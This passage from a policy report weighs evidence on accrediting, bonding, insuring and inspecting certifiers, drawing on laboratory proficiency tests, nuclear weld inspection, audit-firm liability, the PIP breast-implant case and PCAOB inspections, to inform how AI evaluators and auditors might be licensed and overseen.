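Accredited laboratories made fewer errors in every row, but only the EGFR difference is statistically significant. The advantage seems to depend on how new a test is. In the first two years of NRAS testing, accredited laboratories made about half as many errors as the others, and the gap then narrowed. Tack and colleagues suggest that accreditation makes laboratories check a new method properly before using it, while the others learn as they use it. If that is right, accreditation might matter more in AI evaluation, where most tests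 are new, than in an established field.

Experience with the particular test predicted errors somewhat better. Laboratories that handled 10–99 KRAS samples a year made more than twice as many errors as those that handled more. Practice may not explain the whole difference, since doctors may send more samples to laboratories they know to be good. The antibody test for ROS1 showed the opposite pattern, but that result is based on only about 60 observations.

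Other comparisons are less favourable to accreditation. Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues (2025) sent samples of two slightly radioactive materials to 35 laboratories in 25 countries, and 31 reported results. The researchers concluded in *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization* that accreditation did not correlate with accuracy. For phosphate ore, 73% of results from accredited laboratories were accurate, compared with 82% of results from the others.

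Some of their figures also favour accreditation. For the ore, 6% of the accredited laboratories' results were unacceptable, compared with 14% of the other laboratories' results. For the second material, a waste product of fertiliser manufacture, the figures were 10% and 22%. Accreditation may therefore do more to prevent very bad work than to improve ordinary work, which might be enough for a licensing authority. But there were so few laboratories that one or two poor ones could account for the difference, and one overstated the uranium in the ore by a factor of 20. The reference values were also mostly a consensus of the participants' own results, which could share an error.

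*Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* compares two schemes for food laboratories. In an American programme of more than 39,500 samples, laboratories missed over 5% of the harmful microbes. ISO accreditation is uncommon there, but laboratories in a mainly accredited European scheme missed them about as often. The paper calls these data very limited, and one scheme may have been harder than the other.

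### Which laboratories seek accreditation

None of these studies assigned accreditation at random, so their results could overstate or understate its effect. Accreditation takes money and effort, and a well-run laboratory is more likely to seek it and to pass. Such a laboratory might have outperformed others even without accreditation. *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* reports that, among laboratories that had made errors, the accredited ones were more likely to answer a survey about the causes, perhaps because they are more conscientious.

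Selection can also hide a real benefit of accreditation. A careless unaccredited laboratory may never enter a voluntary proficiency test, so the unaccredited laboratories that do take part are probably better than average. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, which covers toxins from mould, found good results from both accredited and unaccredited methods. It points out that many unaccredited laboratories may already work to similar standards, or be preparing to apply for accreditation.

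A better study would follow the same laboratories before and after accreditation, or compare places that made accreditation compulsory at different times, as Barrios did with the accountants.

Practice at the tests may matter more than accreditation. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* reports that accredited and unaccredited laboratories did about equally well in a Chinese scheme assessing how they test for a gene variant linked to severe drug reactions. In the first round, all 13 laboratories that had taken part before got the best score, but only one of the four newcomers did. Laboratories that failed and then corrected their procedures passed every later round. Earlier success predicted later success, although some of the improvement may have come from learning what the organisers expect.

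### Planted flaws in nuclear welds

American nuclear regulators moved from written inspection procedures to tests on metal with known flaws. Inspectors look for cracks in a reactor's pipes and pressure vessel by sending ultrasound through the metal, and until the 1980s the rules prescribed in detail how to do this. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the rules changed because experiments in the 1970s showed the procedures were less reliable than experts believed, and because inspectors in the field missed large cracks that were already leaking.

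Research for the regulator then found that nobody could write a procedure precise enough to tell a crack from a harmless echo caused by the shape or structure of the metal. In 1989 the engineering code adopted a requirement that inspectors, their equipment and their procedures find and measure flaws in test pieces. This matters for rules that call for documented procedures from certifiers, because an inspector could follow an approved procedure correctly and still miss a crack.

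According to the NRC, inspectors pass only if they detect a minimum number of flaws without exceeding a limit on false calls. An experiment with 30 hired web developers shows why the limit is necessary. Each searched a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and those who reported more real holes also tended to report more ones that did not exist. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

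### Credentials for individual AI auditors

The best-known credentials for people who audit AI mostly test knowledge. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Applicants must already hold a recognised audit qualification, and the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions. Some auditors also hold the International Association of Privacy Professionals' AI governance credential, which has a multiple-choice exam too. Neither exam requires candidates to examine an AI system and find its faults.

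Credentials for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors come a little closer to testing whether candidates can find faults. PECB, a Canadian company that certifies individuals, sets scenario questions in which a candidate may have to recognise that a fictional company has broken a requirement. However, the scenario already contains the relevant facts, whereas a real auditor has to find them. PECB's full lead auditor title also requires a record of hours spent on audits, which documents experience but not accuracy. TRECCERT offers similar titles. BABL AI trains and certifies auditors of algorithms, but it is unclear whether its candidates have to find a fault that examiners planted in a working system.

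Computer security has had a harder kind of exam for years. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certification get about a day to break into a set of deliberately vulnerable machines, and must then write a report explaining how they did it. The examiners know the weaknesses are there, so a candidate who finds none fails, however well they can describe the method.

The evidence from factories and laboratories suggests that a course is most useful when it teaches the actual work. A credential in AI governance may therefore be more useful to someone who audits a company's procedures than to someone who tests models.

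### How many faults a test would need

Suppose a licensing authority wants to admit testers who detect 90% of faults and refuse those who detect 60%. It gives each applicant some systems with planted faults and sets the pass mark at 80%. The table shows each tester's chance of passing, assuming that the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one does not help a tester find the next.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | 90% detector passes | 60% detector passes |
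|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 15 | 12 | 94% | 9% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

In a test with five faults, a third of the weak testers pass. Raising the pass mark to five out of five would cut that to 8%, but it would also fail 41% of the good ones. The authority needs 15 faults to keep both kinds of mistake below 10%, and about 20 to bring both down to roughly 5%. Distinguishing a tester who finds 90% of faults from one who finds 80%, with errors of about 10%, would take roughly 80 faults.

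Retakes weaken the test. Someone who detects 60% of faults has a 9% chance of passing the 15-fault version on a single attempt, but about a 25% chance of passing within three attempts. The authority could require a waiting period or further training between attempts, and it would need new faults each time.

The test also needs sound systems. An applicant that flagged 80% of systems at random would reach the pass mark of 12 out of 15 about 65% of the time. If the authority added 15 sound systems, that applicant would wrongly flag about 12 of them and almost certainly exceed a limit of two or three false alarms.

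Real faults vary in difficulty, and some are related. If one technique exposes ten of the 15, a tester who knows it can find all ten, so the test provides much less information about skill than 15 unrelated faults would. The authority would do better to plant several different kinds of fault and require a minimum score on each kind that the licence covers. It would also have to keep the faults secret, because the test would measure memory if applicants knew which ones to expect.

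## Does money at stake make certifiers careful?

The prospect of losing money probably makes certifiers somewhat more careful, but only if they expect somebody to catch their mistakes and expect to bear the loss themselves. No one seems to have directly tested whether a bond or compulsory insurance makes certifiers more accurate. The best evidence comes from accounting, where lawsuits can ruin an audit firm, and from a scandal over breast implants that kept a notified body in court for more than a decade.

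### Three purposes of a financial rule

A rule about a certifier's finances may be meant to ensure that victims can be paid, to deter carelessness, or to keep the certifier from depending on one client. Each purpose requires a different check.

| Purpose | What an authority would need to check |
|---|---|
| Paying victims | The size of the cover, whom it protects and which kinds of failure it includes |
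| Deterring carelessness | How much the certifier itself would lose, and how likely that is |
| Preventing dependence | How much of the certifier's profit comes from its largest client |

A certifier with a $10 million insurance policy might be able to pay every victim in full and lose only the increase in its premium the next year. Most licensing rules that mention money are mainly about paying victims. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is unusual in also requiring certifiers to examine their sources of income.

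### Why larger auditors might be more careful

In the same 1981 paper that defined audit quality, DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more to lose by covering up a fault. A client that changes auditors has to help the new one learn its business, so an established auditor can charge somewhat more than its yearly costs. The client can threaten to end these profits by leaving. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, who may leave if they discover a cover-up. The future profits from those other clients work like collateral for the auditor's honesty, and a firm with many clients has more collateral.

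The argument assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor, which most of the polluting plants in Gujarat did not.

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) considers lawsuits instead of lost clients. It models a market in which investors can claim an auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to have been substandard, so part of the audit fee pays for the right to sue. A wealthy auditor has more to lose in such a lawsuit and therefore a stronger reason to take care.

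Owners can weaken the incentive to be careful by moving their wealth out of reach. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that the richest auditors would incorporate their firms once the law allowed it, and then take money out of them. This is a good argument for a bond, which the owners cannot quietly withdraw.

Large auditors seem to be more accurate than small ones. *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?* (Lennox, 1999) examined reports on British listed companies from 1987 to 1994. Auditors are supposed to warn readers if a company may not survive, so Lennox counted failures to warn before a bankruptcy and warnings about companies that survived as errors. The six largest firms failed to warn 42 times and gave 58 false warnings in 4,511 reports, an accuracy of 97.8%. Smaller firms were less accurate, and the gap was too large to put down to chance.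 The gap remained after Lennox used a statistical model of bankruptcy to adjust for differences between the firms' clients.

An accuracy of 97.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 1.7% of the reports came just before a bankruptcy. An auditor that never warned anybody would have scored about 98.3% across the sample. The large firms had lower rates of both kinds of error, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. These firms may also have had better staff and training, in which case their accuracy had little to do with the money they could lose.

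### Arthur Andersen

One of those six firms was Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years. It had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron to protect the rest of its business.

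The rest of Andersen's business was in real danger. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and it practically disappeared that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Part of the explanation may be that Andersen as a whole had much less at stake in Enron than the people who did the audit. Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge, who could gain a great deal by keeping Enron happy while partners around the world shared the risk. The firm may also have underestimated the chance of exposure. One scandal does not refute Lennox's finding about averages, but it suggests that an authority worried about dependence should look at the income of the office or partner responsible for each client, since Andersen's total accounts would have looked reassuring.

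### When British auditors protected their own money

A change in British law let researchers test what happens when auditors have less of their own money at risk. Before 2001, partners in most British audit firms had unlimited liability, so a partner could lose personal savings over a colleague's negligence. The new law allowed firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs), which protect the personal wealth of partners who did nothing wrong.

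Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, give the example of a partnership that has $50 million in the firm and loses a $150 million lawsuit. Under unlimited liability, the partners lose the $50 million and up to $100 million of their own money. In a limited liability partnership, they still lose the $50 million, but only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

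In theory the change could raise or lower audit quality. Partners in an LLP have less reason to supervise each other or pay for training. But a partner who does careful work can now be sure of keeping their personal wealth, so they have more reason to be careful on their own audits.

Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits by 95 firms between 1999 and 2008. Of these firms, 38 became limited liability partnerships and 57 kept unlimited liability. They compared the change in audit quality at each firm after it switched with the change over the same years at firms that did not switch. They measured quality by how often auditors gave a report other than a clean one, and by signs in the accounts that the client had manipulated its profits.

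No measure of audit quality changed significantly after the switch. Audit fees and the number of clients did not change significantly either, so clients apparently did not think the audits had become worse. The share prices of listed clients also showed no significant reaction.

The partners do seem to have cared about their personal liability. All 14 firms that answered a questionnaire about why they had switched said they did so to protect partners' assets. After switching, firms also took on more listed companies, which are more likely to bring lawsuits, and the share of their fees from listed clients rose by about 2.7 percentage points. Reducing liability may therefore have affected auditors' choice of clients more than how carefully they worked.

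Firms chose whether to switch to limited liability, which weakens the comparison. But eight of the 11 firms that explained why they had kept unlimited liability said they wanted to keep their accounts private, since an LLP has to publish them, and that has no obvious connection with audit quality. A bigger limitation is that nobody repeated the audits, so the researchers had to rely on indirect signs of quality.

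After the reform, a negligent partner could still lose everything, and so could the firm. The study is good evidence that making partners pay for their colleagues' mistakes adds little, but it cannot show what would happen if nobody had to pay. Lennox and Li discuss a Chinese study by Firth and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. It found that partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely to issue critical reports than companies that protected even negligent auditors' personal wealth. This may mean that auditors are tougher when their own money is at risk. Lennox and Li suggest that China's weaker institutions could also explain the difference, because auditors there had fewer other reasons to be careful.

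### What TÜV Rheinland certified at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants across Europe. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification group. Medical device law at the time required notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state took on the liability, much as the AI Act does now.

According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined PIP's design file and approved the design in March 2004. The file specified a gel made by the American company NuSil.

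In October 2002, PIP began filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for use in the human body. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010. TÜV had visited PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without recording a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

Before TÜV's announced visits, PIP switched production to the approved silicone and hid every trace of the other kind, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court. A commercial court in Toulon criticised TÜV for never taking an implant from the production line to analyse its contents, and for never visiting NuSil.

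PIP's purchasing records would have revealed the fraud. The company deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from the database but left the entries for NuSil gel unchanged. Those entries showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and could have discovered that something was wrong by comparing the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made.

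TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and might have had gel in stock. It also pointed out that under professional standards, including the 2006 edition of ISO/IEC 17021, certifiers were supposed to examine samples and did not have to check all materials unless there was a warning sign. The French courts nevertheless considered a year without any purchases an obvious anomaly. They faulted TÜV for a lack of vigilance but did not find that it had known about the fraud. In DeAngelo's terms, this was a failure to discover, so stricter rules on conflicts of interest might not have prevented it.

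### Whether TÜV Rheinland had to pay

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, and its insurance policy with Allianz was of little use to women abroad because it covered harm only in French territory. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this limit was not indirect discrimination by nationality (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz*). The reinsurer Gen Re (2019) estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide, and thought that many had sued the notified body partly because the manufacturer lacked adequate cover.

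One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records (*The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017). But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

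Some news reports treated this as a complete victory for TÜV, including DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), which said TÜV was not liable. The Bundesgerichtshof did dismiss Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, but in another case in 2020 it ruled that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages for breaking the law on medical devices. In that case, a health insurer wanted TÜV to repay about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The court found that the women had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP, and it sent the case back to a court in Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV had broken that law.

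French courts reversed one another's rulings over a longer period. The table draws on the Cour de cassation's rulings and on accounts from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021) and Le Quotidien du Médecin (*Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Held TÜV liable |
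| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Cleared TÜV |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 judgment and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Held TÜV liable in two further cases |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Held TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed TÜV's fault in a case from Aix-en-Provence but sent the question of damages to Lyon |

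Another article in Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV had to pay about 1,700 women a total of €5.8 million after the first judgment, and that the women had to repay it when the appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million in total. It rejected 6,205 other claims because those women had not proved with documents that they had the model TÜV had certified.

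The Cour de cassation reopened the question of damages because the Aix judgment contradicted itself. That judgment had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. In another ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation found a start date of September 2006 too late, because the purchasing records had looked suspicious before then. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), the court later confirmed in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable.

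The PIP case is a strong argument for making certifiers able to pay compensation. The manufacturer had collapsed, and TÜV was one of the few parties left with money. A small certifier with a $500,000 bond like Nevada's could have paid those 13,456 women about $37 each. But TÜV still took years to pay, because it had good lawyers and the law was unclear.

The case is weaker evidence about deterrence. TÜV had a large business to protect, and this did not make its auditors compare two sets of figures. But between 1997 and 2010 TÜV could hardly have known whether patients could sue it, since judges still disagreed about this years later. A clear rule that certifiers must pay for careless work might have had more effect.

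### When cheating stops paying

A certifier that keeps quiet about a fault usually protects several years of fees, not just the single contract in the earlier bond example, and it also risks its licence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifier finds a serious fault in a client's system and knows that reporting it would lose the client. The client brings in $50,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, so silence is worth $250,000. The certifier has posted a $500,000 bond and would lose all of it if somebody exposed the cover-up. For simplicity, the certifier cares only about money and values future profits as much as present ones.

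If the bond is the only penalty, a certifier profits from staying silent whenever its chance of being caught is below 50%, because the expected loss from the $500,000 bond is then less than the $250,000 that a long client relationship is worth. Few regulators could catch half of all false reports. A 10% chance of being caught would deter a certifier that considered only the coming year's profit, so the value of a long relationship makes certifiers much harder to deter.

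Losing the licence can cost much more than losing the bond. A certifier that loses its licence gives up its future profit from every client, including the one it was trying to keep. The chance at which silence stops paying is then:

break-even chance = profit from this client / (bond + future profit from all clients)

With ten similar clients, that is $250,000 / ($500,000 + $2,500,000), or 8.3%. The table shows the result for certifiers of different sizes.

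| Number of similar clients | Bond only | Licence only | Bond and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

These numbers illustrate DeAngelo's argument. The bond matters to a certifier with one client, because that certifier has little else to lose, but it hardly matters to one with 40. If a regulator repeated a random 5% of reports and exposed every false one among them, that would deter the certifier with 40 clients but not the one with ten.

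The threat of losing the licence works only if the certifier believes it. An authority that needs every certifier it has may be reluctant to close one down. If it revoked the licence in only one in five proven cases, the break-even chance for the certifier with ten clients would rise from 8.3% to 25%.

Dependence on one client has an even larger effect. If a certifier still expects $2.5 million in total future profit but half of it comes from a single client, its break-even chance for that client rises to about 42%. To bring it back to 8.3%, the authority would have to raise the bond from $500,000 to $12.5 million. Certifiers would probably find it much easier to meet a limit on the share of income from any one client than to post a bond that large.

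The same calculation applies to carelessness. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of losing both the bond and the licence by one percentage point. The expected loss for the certifier with ten clients is then $30,000, of which the bond accounts for only $5,000. A certifier that considers only money will skip the test if running it costs more than $30,000. If the bond pays out only for fraud or broken rules, as Nevada's does, an honest but careless certifier may not risk losing it at all.

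### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can remove a certifier's financial reason to be careful. For example, a certifier might face average claims of $60,000 a year if it is careless and $20,000 if it is careful, with the extra care costing $30,000 a year. Without insurance, it saves $10,000 a year by being careful. If insurance covers all claims and every certifier pays the same premium, it still spends $30,000 on care but saves nothing.

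If an insurer can tell careful certifiers from careless ones and charges the careless ones $40,000 more, care is worth its cost again. The insurer can also make the certifier pay part of each claim, but in this example paying half would make care worth only $20,000 to the certifier, which is less than care costs.

In theory, insurance does no harm under certain conditions. Feess and Nell (1998) showed in a model that auditors and managers can both have the right incentives if strict liability is combined with contingent audit fees and fairly priced insurance. Under strict liability, the auditor pays even if nobody proves negligence. This combination would be hard to put into practice because California and Illinois both restrict contingent fees for AI audits, and an insurer can set a fair price only if it knows how good each auditor is.

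Insurers have struggled to judge the risk of covering auditors. Lennox and Li cite figures from Britain's accounting institute showing that open claims against the six largest audit firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. The average of the three largest claims grew from about £39 million to £487 million. Old data no longer helped insurers predict new claims, and many became unwilling to cover auditors, especially the largest firms. There is little sign that insurers responded by sorting careful firms from careless ones. If insurers became unwilling to cover certifiers in a field where insurance was compulsory, good certifiers would have to stop work along with bad ones.

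Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so the victims of a dishonest certifier may get nothing from its insurer.

### Insurance for AI certifiers

AI certifiers can evidently get some kind of financial cover, since accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 requires it. It is less clear whether anyone sells them the specialist insurance that Shea Brown of BABL AI wants, or a policy that rewards careful testing.

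Insurers have shown more visible interest in the companies that build and use AI than in certifiers. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for companies sued because an AI tool performed worse than it should have. An insurer that sells such policies has a reason to find out which certifiers are accurate, because it pays when a certified system fails. It could charge developers a lower premium if their certifier has a good record, which would reward accuracy even if the certifier's own insurance policy did not.

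The price of insurance for certifiers will also depend on whom injured people can sue. California dropped a provision from SB 813 that would have given certified developers legal protection. That protection might have led more people to sue the certifier instead, much as PIP's bankruptcy did. Fathom notes that companies using AI cannot yet rely on an evaluation as part of a legal defence. Until courts or legislators settle who is liable, insurers setting premiums have to guess how often certifiers will lose in court as well as how often they make mistakes.

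## Does checking certifiers' work achieve more than screening applicants?

Checking finished work probably improves certification more than stricter entry requirements do, but no study seems to have tested one against the other. The closest comparison comes from accounting, where auditors open to inspection by an American regulator were tougher on their clients than auditors whose governments kept the regulator's inspectors out. The record of the EU's checks on notified bodies is much less clear.

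### How an overseer checks finished work

After a certifier has finished its work, the overseer picks some of the reports to examine. It publishes what went wrong and can punish the certifier or withdraw its approval. The certifier doesn't know beforehand which jobs the overseer will pick, so it can't save its best staff for them, as it could for an audit that ANAB has arranged to witness.

| Check | What the overseer does | What it can reveal | Example |
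|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the certifier | Visits the office and reads procedures and files | Weak procedures, missing skills | EU joint assessments |
| File review | Reads the papers behind a particular audit | Tests the certifier skipped, conclusions without evidence | American inspections of auditors |
| Back-check | Measures the same thing again | Wrong results, whether dishonest or mistaken | Gujarat's pollution audits |

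Of these, only a back-check compares the certifier's result with a second measurement. A file review can catch an auditor who never did the work, but an auditor who hides a fault can also leave it out of the file.

The chance of review also matters. Suppose an auditor has ten clients, and every third year an inspector reviews two of that year's ten audits. Each audit then has a 1 in 15 chance of review, or about 7%. Even if the inspector spots every cover-up, that is slightly too low to deter the ten-client certifier in the earlier example, who stopped profiting from silence when the chance of being caught reached 8.3%. Annual visits would raise the chance of review to 20%.

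Withdrawal is a weak threat if nobody goes looking for bad work. California's register of auditors, for example, relies on complaints instead of inspections.

### Inspections of American auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, which must register with the board. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the board must inspect an audit firm at least once every three years, or annually if it has 100 or more listed clients, as six firms do. The board must also publish a report on each inspection, and it issues more than 150 a year.

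The most widely used measure in these reports is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct, so a deficiency rate measures how well auditors did their work and doesn't directly count the errors they let through.

An audit firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. After the board approves the final version, the firm can ask the SEC, which oversees the board, to review the findings before publication. Both procedures are confidential.

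### Which auditors left the market

More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients each stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) compares them with the small auditors that stayed. Those that left had more often avoided their profession's peer reviews or broken the board's rules, and reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. After they left, their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive.

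DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audits by giving bad auditors a reason to leave. If so, the prospect of inspection led weak firms to screen themselves out, which is part of what a licence is meant to achieve. This could also explain some of the voluntary withdrawals on ANAB's list.

But their measures of quality mostly show how an auditor behaved towards reviewers. A small firm with two listed clients might skip a peer review, and later drop those clients, because the paperwork wasn't worth it. The extra warnings are better evidence, though the new auditors may have issued them because they were more cautious with an unfamiliar company.

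Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, tested the same claim by looking at how often clients later had to correct their accounts, and at clients' discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and may indicate manipulation. They did not find that the small auditors that left were worse on these measures than the small firms that took over their clients.

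Both results could be right. The auditors that left seem to have been worse at complying with reviews, but it is doubtful whether their audits let through more errors. Corrections and accruals are indirect signs of errors, so Fargher and colleagues could have missed a real difference.

### Auditors that inspectors could not reach

Departures after 2002 are hard to attribute to inspections because the Act changed many other things at the same time. *Blind Spots*, an early conference version of a study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux, explains how studying foreign auditors avoids this problem. Some governments, citing sovereignty, forbid the board to inspect auditors on their territory, even those who audit companies listed in the United States.

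Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began, and the effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

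Both groups had to register with the board, so registration can't explain the difference. This comparison is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether checking achieves more than screening alone. It covers the threat of inspection as well as its direct effects, since auditors in countries that allowed inspections might have taken more care before any inspector arrived.

However, the governments chose whether to admit inspectors, and those that refused may have differed in other ways that began to matter only later. More warnings also don't necessarily mean more accurate warnings, because an auditor could protect itself by warning about healthy companies. The drop in signs of manipulated profits is harder to explain by caution alone.

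*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* gives two reasons why inspections could fail. Inspectors may pick atypical audits, in which case fixing the faults they find would not improve the rest of the firm's work. Fixing faults also costs money and leads to more critical opinions, either of which may prompt a client to dismiss the auditor. The paper cites earlier research that found little evidence of American companies changing auditors after a bad inspection report. Publishing inspection reports therefore seems to put little pressure on auditors through their clients, and any improvement probably depends more on auditors' fear of the regulator.

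### Joint assessments of notified bodies

The EU began to look harder at the certifiers of medical devices, known as notified bodies, after one of them missed signs of fraud in a manufacturer's purchasing records in the PIP scandal. Until then, each country had supervised its own certifiers. Maxwell's *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies* describes a voluntary programme of joint assessments that started in January 2013. An implementing regulation followed in September. The EU's plan of action after PIP had sped it up, according to JAMS's *Information for notified bodies*.

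The assessors found problems, but apparently no general collapse of standards. FDAnews' *EU is 'Raising the Bar' on Notified Bodies, Joint Audits Report Shows* quotes an interim report that called compliance "generally satisfactory" but identified multiple issues with organisation and quality management. FDAnews' *Joint Audits of Notified Bodies Show EU Is 'Raising the Bar'* adds that the planning, scope and depth of surveillance could be improved. Shortcomings there were serious after PIP, because surveillance is how a notified body checks on a manufacturer after certification. SRA's *Report highlights flaws among EU device notified bodies* says regulators found the results of the audits from February 2013 to May 2014 both reassuring and concerning.

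It is unclear how many notified bodies lost their designation, gave it up or had it narrowed because of these assessments. Citeline's *More EU Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* reports that the number working under the old device laws kept falling, but a notified body can also stop operating because of a merger or because the work is no longer profitable.

The EU replaced those laws with two stricter regulations in 2017, one for medical devices in general and one for diagnostic tests, and every notified body had to apply again. In December 2020, 49 bodies were designated under the old laws, excluding Turkish ones, according to *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020). Seven of these had either not applied under the general device regulation or withdrawn their application. Some may have expected to fail, but others may have decided that the new rules weren't worth the expense. Across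 the two regulations, the joint teams had reviewed 34 plans for correcting problems and given 24 final opinions, so most applicants evidently had something to correct.

Checks now continue after approval. Joint teams must completely reassess a notified body three years after its designation takes effect and every fourth year after that, according to MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022). In July 2026 the Commission published member states' summaries of their 2025 monitoring and on-site assessments (European Commission, *Monitoring notified bodies*, 2026).

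Nobody seems to have shown that the joint assessments made devices safer. Even in a good study, it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the 2017 regulations, which also required more clinical evidence from manufacturers. Counting reported accidents would not settle the question either, because the same reforms encouraged doctors and patients to report incidents. The number of reports could therefore rise while devices became safer.

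### Evaluation by public bodies

A government can also do the evaluation itself, which removes the client's fee. A little evidence suggests this helps. Pierce and Snyder cite research in which California's state-run stations passed fewer cars than private ones.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to work out when public bodies should audit advanced AI. Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The paper scores each industry on factors such as the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved.

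Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. Government staff are heavily involved in judging aircraft, for example, while private firms do most of the work on radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the auditor must see sensitive information, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
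2. Decide who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially if the testers need to look inside the model. Under public supervision, private firms could run standard benchmarks and audit a developer's governance and most of its security. Private auditors might later take over some of the public bodies' work, as they did in aviation and several other fields after public bodies had learned enough from their access to write standard procedures.

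The comparison describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether it works. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Governments may instead have taken over aviation audits for political or historical reasons. Some of the scores are also crude. For instance, the score for how much importance the public attaches to a risk is based on the number of Google News results.

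### How many staff a public evaluator would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. They counted the staff at American public bodies and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, roughly the size of the US industry in 2024.

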